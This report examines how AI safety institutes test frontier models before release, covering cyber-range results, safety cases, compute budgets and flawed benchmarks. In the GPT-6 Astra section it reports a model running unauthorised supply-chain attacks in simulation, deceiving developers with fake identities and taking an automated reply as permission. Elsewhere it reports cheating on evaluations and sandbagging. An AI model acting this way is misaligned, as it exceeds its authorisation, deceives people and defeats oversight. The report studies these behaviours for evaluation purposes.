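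Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer. It has to include enough detail for the developer to fix problems, but doesn't want to reveal its full method. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that the agency does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate and aims to publish only some of its results. The developer then decides whether to release the model, using its own tests and the institute's report.

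### Three tiers of testing

No institute can run every test on every model before launch, so in 2024 UK AISI started with quick tests and ran slower ones when the results were worrying.

| Tier | When to use it | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | To spot possible concerns quickly | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2. Standard | When tier 1 suggests a relevant increase over the best earlier models in an area of concern | Elicitation tailored to the model, new ways of attacking its safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
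| 3. Elevated | After a significant jump in ability or worrying findings in tier 2 | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

The institute was still piloting this scheme and described it as an ideal to work towards. Running all three tiers in sequence could easily take more than a month. A large uplift study would be hard to fit in, since the novices in the biology trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory.

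The scheme depends on how well light tests can substitute for more resource-intensive ones, which UK AISI called a key open question. If the light tests miss a danger, the institute may never run the better ones. Suppose the light tests flag 70% of the models with a dangerous ability, the standard tests catch 90% of those, and the elevated tests confirm 95% of those. The sequence then finds about 60% of the dangerous models. Even perfect tests in the later tiers could not raise that above 70%.

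A quick test can replace a longer one if its task is easier than the dangerous task and requires the same skills, and the model fails it despite serious elicitation. A model that cannot break into an unprotected computer is unlikely to take over a well-defended network. But the light tier has little time for elicitation, so a failure there may be only weak evidence that the model lacks the skills. Success on an easy task is also inconclusive, because the model might still fail the dangerous one.

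UK AISI does not seem to have formally replaced the tiers. None of the posts listed on its blog up to late October 2026 announces a successor. The institute has published principles for evaluating safeguards and a protocol for elicitation experiments. It also released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test while the results are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. Like the tiers, it puts the most effort where quick results leave the most doubt.

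The 2024 scheme treated automated tests as quick and fairly shallow, separate from experts' slower work. This part of the scheme looks dated. Zero Energy is automated, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier simulated networks.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026

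Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model publicly because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. It gave selected partners access so that they could secure their software. According to The Star, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

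UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish it. The institute gave the model access to the network and explicitly told it to attack. The model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps with the same number of attempts and the same computing budget. The institute expected a larger budget to improve the results.

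In May, the institute reported on a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed to complete Cooling Tower.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and with six it runs from about 26% to 88%. If both versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The new success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the later version was really better.

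According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the stronger version is the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If so, the institute's first report covered a weaker version than the partners were already using. Epoch AI thinks this explains some of the disagreement over whether Mythos was overhyped. The early version was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but the partners' version was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks.

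The first test was still good evidence that the partners' version could take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gave it access and told it to attack. A new version of a model usually keeps the abilities of the previous one, unless the developer has tried to remove them, but it is much less likely to keep the inabilities. In April, Mythos got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of Cooling Tower, so the institute warned against concluding that it could not attack industrial systems. Anyone who had drawn that conclusion would have had to change their mind in May.

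Neither test shows that Mythos could break into a well-defended company. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The success rate of 6 in 10 applies to one simulated network, so it's not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. It also doesn't show what the public could do with a later release, which might have different safeguards.

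### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

UK AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of its task. The institute gave a pre-release version a security test inside a simulation, without the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous activity. On 28 September, UK AISI announced that Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

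Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It also put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) notes that no real systems were involved.

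The institute rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions were not the whole explanation. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. It's unclear how often Astra would have stopped if a person had said no.

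In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra had never tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. Both sets of results could be right, since the tasks were different. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI had seen before, which would not necessarily prevent other kinds.

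OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Six days later, the company amended it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". UK AISI's results illustrate this.

The classifiers are separate from the model, so switching them off probably affects how often attacks succeed more than how often Astra attempts them. The version that OpenAI released might therefore still attempt such attacks, unless OpenAI changed the model's behaviour before the launch. The 29.2% attack rate should not be applied to ordinary sessions, because most customers set Astra very different tasks and UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour. The findings matter more for the small group of testers with access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions,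 assuming that they face fewer restrictions.

UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its environment was not real. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model might attack more freely if it thought nobody could get hurt, or behave better if it suspected a test. The institute said only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

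### Safety cases

Developers still need to argue from test results that a model is safe to release. UK AISI has worked since 2024 on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The simplest safety case is that the model cannot do the harm in question, and the institute published a template for such arguments in November 2024. Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones rules out that argument for attacks on weakly defended networks. The developer of such a model has to rely on safeguards or limit who can use it.

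Suppose a developer wants to sell a model with this ability through its own website. It claims that for the next six months, the sale will not enable unskilled people to take over small companies' networks. A very short safety case might have four premises:

| Premise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Unskilled people cannot take over these networks without the model's help | General research, such as experiments with novices |
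| Getting that help takes at least 40 hours of work to get past the website's safeguards | A test of the actual model with the actual safeguards |
| Unskilled people almost never persist for 40 hours | General research on how such attackers behave |
| They cannot get the model elsewhere or use a version with weaker safeguards | Checks of the developer's security and of the versions it offers |

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. If each independently has a 90% chance of being true, there is only about a 66% chance that all of them are. If one is false, the conclusion could still be true, but the argument would no longer support it.

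General research cannot establish the second premise. Even if studies show that a type of filter usually works well, the developer may have configured it badly, or the new model may phrase its answers in ways the filter misses. So testers have to try to break through the safeguards on the version that will be released.

That test alone is not enough either, because the testers are experts. What UK AISI's red team does in six hours might take an amateur weeks, and only research comparing experts with amateurs can give a reasonable estimate. An expert could also publish a successful method that amateurs could copy in minutes, which would make the third premise true but irrelevant. The developer therefore needs to keep checking for new methods after the release and revise the safety case when one appears.

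The deployment setting matters as well. An argument for giving Mythos Preview to selected partners might rest on who they are and what they use it for. Such an argument would not support a public release, even of the same checkpoint.

### What developers do with the results

The best-documented effect of government testing is that developers fix weak safeguards. According to The Star, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems the team finds and report back. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also says that the collaboration led to stronger safeguards in widely used products.

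One of OpenAI's examples involves ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product, but OpenAI says CAISI's red teaming took place after the release, so users may have been exposed to the flaws for a while. These accounts come from the organisations involved, which have an interest in showing that their partnership works.

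There is much less evidence that government tests delay releases. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos Preview when UK AISI published its findings, although the institute may have shared some privately beforehand. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra after its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities. Neither case shows that a government's findings changed a release date.

It's also hard to find a clear case of a developer ignoring a finding. The Star reports that UK AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini. Those models are on sale, so such gaps evidently don't rule out a release, but the developers may have fixed the worst of them first. Gooding's article on the release of OpenAI's Astra, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, already mentioned independent tests in which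 the model had gone beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI released it anyway, but could reasonably argue that customers would use Astra with the safeguards on.

There is too little public information to determine how much influence these tests have. UK AISI shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot tell how often its reports reach developers before a launch or how often developers reject its advice. For each test, the institute could publish which version it tested, when the developer received the results and when the model was released. These details would reveal little that could help an attacker and would at least show whether the findings arrived in time to affect the release decision.

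## How well do published research findings carry over to a particular model?

An evaluator with two weeks before a launch has to rely on published research for much of the evidence. In the safety case for a model that can take over small networks, for example, two of the four premises rest on general studies of novices and attackers. Even sound studies can mislead someone deciding on a new model, because that model may be more capable than the ones studied, or run with a larger budget or better software. Some tests also fail to measure the ability they are named after.

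### A trial of last year's models

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public laboratory trial of its kind. Most participants were undergraduates, and their tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Only about 6% completed all the core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, and this rate differed little between the two groups.

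The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the main result does not show that AI was useless. The researchers' pooled estimate, which makes better use of the data, is that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with an interval reaching up to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

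The upper limit of 2.62 is little help to someone deciding whether to release a model in September 2026, because it applies to the models of summer 2025. The AI group started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, so the trial hardly tested even the newest models of that summer. The interval accounts for chance in which people and tasks the trial included, but not for a better model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

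The internet group's result has held up much better. Very few novices finish this work in eight weeks without AI, and new OpenAI models don't change that. Anyone who repeats the trial with a newer model can roughly predict how the comparison group will do, and will know to recruit more people.

The researchers' account of where people got stuck is still useful. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Assembling DNA was harder because the models had to analyse genetic sequences, and they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. An evaluator could put similar questions to a new model in an afternoon. If it makes the same mistakes, the 2025 finding probably still holds for that step. If it answers correctly, one of the main obstacles is gone and the trial is a poor guide to the new model's effect. Hong and colleagues mention that newer biology-specific tools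 already make significantly fewer errors of this kind.

Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. A model that designs DNA perfectly could still be bad at teaching people to keep their cells free of contamination.

The trial also left out some of the difficulty of a real attempt, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More skilled users might get more help from the same models, although the participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

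### What a bigger budget reveals

The second problem can arise even when the model is the one researchers studied. On 3 July 2026, UK AISI warned that low-budget evaluations could lead people to underestimate a model and so distort decisions about its release, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

UK AISI's briefing *More compute, more capability* measures computing budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It measures cyber ability by the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

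A small token budget limits models most on long tasks. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed budget therefore gives the model enough tokens for short tasks but cuts it off during long ones. On The Last Ones, the simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

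Newer models also gained more from the extra budget, so progress looked faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. A developer who used the slower trend to predict the ability of next year's model would overestimate its safety.

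The token budget used in a test could easily change a release decision. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. The institute found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, which in this example would be between five and six. An evaluator who saw the score rise from 5% to 10% after one doubling would have good reason to keep raising the budget.

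An individual run at the larger budget costs about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which a criminal could easily afford. Evaluators pay much more in total because they have to repeat many tasks several times.

Evaluators can't correct old scores by adding a standard amount, because extra computing raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the usual token budgets for five public benchmarks with larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Nearly doubling the already large budget for SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, also added 0.3 points.

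The effect also depended on whether the model received feedback on its answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. The extra attempts added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. The first condition is closer to hacking, since attackers usually find out whether they got in. Someone who asks a model for medical advice may not find out for months whether it was right. A published score measured with feedback could therefore be badly wrong for a use without it, and vice versa.

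UK AISI now tests models at several compute budgets and looks for the point at which more compute stops helping them solve harder tasks. Beyond that point, a failure is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability, at least with those tools and that way of using the compute. If a published study stopped while scores were still rising, its results are only a lower limit on what the model can do.

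### One model, several scores

Scores also depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

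The higher score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Turning off Astra's reasoning made little difference with the second harness. Astra still scored 96.7%, far more than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

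ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, much like an explanatory trial. The Provider Adapter is better for measuring what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The results are misleading only when people compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so it was still far better than Sol, but the popular comparison exaggerated the gap.

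Someone deciding whether to release a model needs results from the harness that customers will use. If the concern is misuse, they also need results from the best harness an attacker could reasonably build. A study that treats every developer alike may not have used either harness.

Even with the harness fixed, evaluators can get several answers from the same runs. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks before publishing its findings in June. METR usually gives the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

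| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is quite right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, though it may just have found an easier way, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Excluding those runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. It would be better to remove the loopholes and run the tasks again, but AISI worries in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that faster releases may leave evaluators too little time to do so.

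The choice of figure matters a lot when comparing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion was reasonable but indirect, because the test of Sol itself had failed.

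Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so any of these results could be a poor guide to their behaviour after release.

### When a test measures the wrong thing

A test can also have the right model, budget and harness but the wrong content. SWE-bench Verified was long a standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects, and a model has to write code that passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using the test.

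OpenAI checked 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, which caused many correct solutions to fail. In another, the instructions described one bug but the tests checked for three.

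About 16% of the problems in the set are flawed, so a capable and honest programmer would struggle to score much more than 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for the test to measure further progress.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. When given little more than a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the solution, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Memorization therefore raised scores and unfair tests lowered them, and nobody can tell from a model's score how large either effect was.

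An impossible task lowers the score of every model that doesn't cheat by the same amount, so it does little harm to a ranking, but it matters more to a developer who compares the score with a fixed capability threshold. Memorised answers can distort rankings too, because developers train their models on different material.

OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks of the same sort, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while a team of software engineers identified 249. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%.

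Yet the best models passed 80.3% of these tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. They could score this high despite the broken tasks partly because some of the broken tests accept incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Models probably did get much better at programming in those eight months, but the scores are a poor measure of how much.

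OpenAI says results like these inform its deployment and safety decisions. A broken programming test designed to compare models can therefore also affect a release.

Fixing individual questions is not enough if they measure the wrong ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences and called for better evidence that tests measure what their authors claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. The first is convergent validity, which means that models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should tend to do well on another. The second is discriminant validity, which means that scores on those tests should agree less closely with scores on tests of a different ability.

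Many AI benchmarks do not clearly distinguish the capability they are meant to measure from other capabilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Model rankings from benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed only as closely with each other as with rankings from benchmarks of a different capability, such as knowledge. Some benchmarks agreed more closely with tests of a different capability than with tests of their own.

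When benchmarks rank models similarly, a high score on a test of some dangerous skill may mostly reflect general ability. A developer who wants to know about that specific skill, perhaps after trying to remove it from a model, could learn very little from the published ranking. Similar rankings don't prove that the benchmarks are worthless, because larger and better-trained models tend to be better at most things, and even perfect tests of reasoning and knowledge would rank them similarly.

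The most important question for a release decision is whether scores predict what happens outside the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, describes the relationship between academic scores and practical usefulness as "relatively unmapped". The laboratory trial was a rare direct check, and scores on the biology question sets predicted its results poorly.

### What a hurried test cannot supply

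Researchers found most of these problems by taking the time to look for them. An evaluator working to a launch date seldom has that time and must rely on research for several things.

One is a human baseline. In the laboratory trial, four novices completed the task with AI and five others completed it without AI. If there had been no comparison group, it would have been easy to conclude that AI had enabled the four to do something very difficult. Recruiting a comparison group takes months, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before it launched ARC-AGI-3.

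Evaluators also need proxies that researchers have already checked. A quick test of DNA assembly is useful because the trial showed that real novices got stuck there. UK AISI's finding about task length and tokens is also useful. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a 20-hour attack can infer from it that a million tokens will almost certainly be too few. The finding is a much better starting point than guessing, though the relationship is approximate and so far covers only cybersecurity and software.

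The error rates of evaluators' own tools, like the sensitivity of a capability test, have to come from work on other models. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to find cheating, and estimated how often the monitor misses it by testing the monitor on examples that people had already identified. Its researchers have also tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, according to the list of work on the AISI blog.

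Finally, research can explain a result, which helps evaluators predict a model's performance elsewhere. They can predict very little from GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% on a set of puzzle games, but much more from the explanation that the harness discarded its reasoning after every move. Sol should have similar trouble with any long task in such a harness, but not with short questions that need only one answer. Evaluators can check both predictions quickly and look for the same problem in the harness they plan to use for the next model.

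### When a finding carries over

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, is a good example of applying an earlier finding carefully. METR had already concluded that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of human control. It applied that conclusion to the new model because the model's design, its training incentives and what it could do in the world had not changed in important ways. This saved METR a lot of work, but it also measured the new model's 50% time horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, and found that this was in line with the trend.

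An evaluator can most reasonably apply a published finding to a particular model when they know what has changed since the study and have some reason to think the changes do not matter. A developer that has only made its model faster can reuse much more of the research than one that has given its model a new way to remember its work. If the developer won't say what it changed, the evaluator should be much more cautious.

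The researchers should also have tested their models under conditions at least as favourable as those the new model's users will have. This applies mainly to reassuring findings. If a model failed to take over a network with a small budget and a poor harness, somebody has to find out whether it would still fail with a larger budget. A model that succeeded under those conditions can presumably still do so with better ones.

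The test should measure the outcome of interest, or researchers should have shown that it predicts that outcome. The conclusion should also hold under reasonable changes in scoring. For example, all three of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol support the claim that its time horizon is probably more than five hours, but only one supports the claim that it is less than 40 hours.

The remaining differences between the study and the release matter less if the result leaves a large margin, but several modest differences can use it up quickly because their effects multiply. Suppose a published study finds that a model has an 80% time horizon of 2 hours on cyber tasks when given 2.5 million tokens per task. Six months later, a developer is about to release the model's successor and worries about attacks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The study seems to leave a twentyfold margin.

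If UK AISI's figures are typical, an attacker who uses 50 million tokens raises the old model's horizon to 14 hours. If ability doubles every 91 days, the slowest rate in The Decoder's range, the successor's horizon is about four times as long, or 56 hours. This is a rough estimate, and UK AISI says its trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But the estimate is enough to show that the developer can't rely on the old study and has to test the successor.

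## What can others learn from tests of particular models?

The doubling time in that last estimate came from testing successive models on the same tasks. UK AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies until it published the pooled results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Tests of one model can therefore be useful to people who will never use it, provided the testers plan for this and publish enough.

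### From single tests to a general finding

Pooling test results requires a fixed set of tasks, since scores may otherwise rise only because the tasks got easier. It also requires comparable elicitation, meaning similar effort to bring out what each model can do. In one experiment, UK AISI spent two weeks improving a model's tools and instructions, and the model's score on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

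General claims also depend on how many models were tested. UK AISI usually repeated each task ten times per model, but the sample for any such claim is still only about 30 models.

Testers should also choose the models by a stated rule. The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 that were at the frontier and likely to be used in high-stakes settings. Many of its graphs plot the best score so far, so the line never falls. These choices suit a minister who wants to know what the strongest model can do, but readers can learn little from them about a typical model.

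Some findings require testing many models. UK AISI compared models' scores on a set of hard science questions with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to misuse.

Evaluators can also use old records to study new questions. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past test runs for signs of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. It found no model reasoning openly about doing this, though a few detected that they were in a test and acted differently. The institute could run this search only because it had kept full transcripts as well as scores.

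In the report, UK AISI plotted some models from before 2025 at their original release dates, although it had tested later versions of them. This weakness makes the early models look better than they were at release, and progress since then look slower.

### The cyber doubling time

UK AISI measures progress in hacking by fitting a curve through the best models' 80% time horizons on its "narrow cyber suite" of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, measured by how long tasks take an expert.

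In November 2025, the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, but in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. In July, The Decoder reported an even shorter doubling time, which suggests a faster trend.

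These figures partly reflect which models the institute included. The 8-month trend in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month trend starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024. Dropping the slower early years would shorten the doubling time even if the pace had not changed since. But the 4.7-month figure does not depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate data on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

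The evidence for the trend is weakest for the newest models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The suite can therefore show that these models have long horizons, but not how long. The human times are also uncertain, because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

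The institute also limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task in this series. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the scores comparable, but a developer about to release a model still needs a separate test with a higher limit.

UK AISI claims only that a model would perform similarly on other tasks "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". The suite's tasks are self-contained and cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. The institute does not claim to know how the results would translate to real systems with active defenders.

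Others can still use the results. UK AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download and modify, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, a cyber ability that first appears in a closed model in April will reach freely available models between August and November. Companies can use this estimate to plan their defences without knowing anything about the next closed model.

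### Three attempts to test the same models together

General findings are more convincing when different laboratories get the same results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has run three joint exercises to find out whether they do.

In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on GSM8K, a set of primary school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The British and American margins of error were 0.6 points or less, so chance could not explain the gap. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced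 the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's final answer and how long they let it reason. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, had a different cause. The model scored 82.7 in the US test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. The institutes would have had to agree beforehand whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance with simple instructions.

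*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise, from early 2025. It used over 6,000 newly translated prompts to test whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 hold up in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. The results come from a single run per language, so small differences between languages don't mean much.

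The third exercise covered AI agents. The network published it in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly 23% and 28% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely. The AI judges were usually too lenient, so an institute that relied on them alone would overestimate the agents' safety.

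In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that in the cybersecurity tests, the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. On one benchmark, the two models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the tasks. Repeating each task five times reduced the uncertainty considerably, but repeating it ten times reduced it only a little more.

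The joint test's finding about token budgets shows the risk of generalizing from such tests. Neither model improved much with more than a million tokens, but a year later the best models improved a great deal with 50 million.

The published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. UK AISI's summary says that Model F got worse as testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model E hardly changed. The full report says that Model E got worse and Model F hardly changed. The report's statistical analysis supports its version, so the summary probably swapped the two models. The network published enough detail for readers to notice the contradiction, but it did not name the models, so readers can't repeat the test to resolve it.

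### What the institutes agreed

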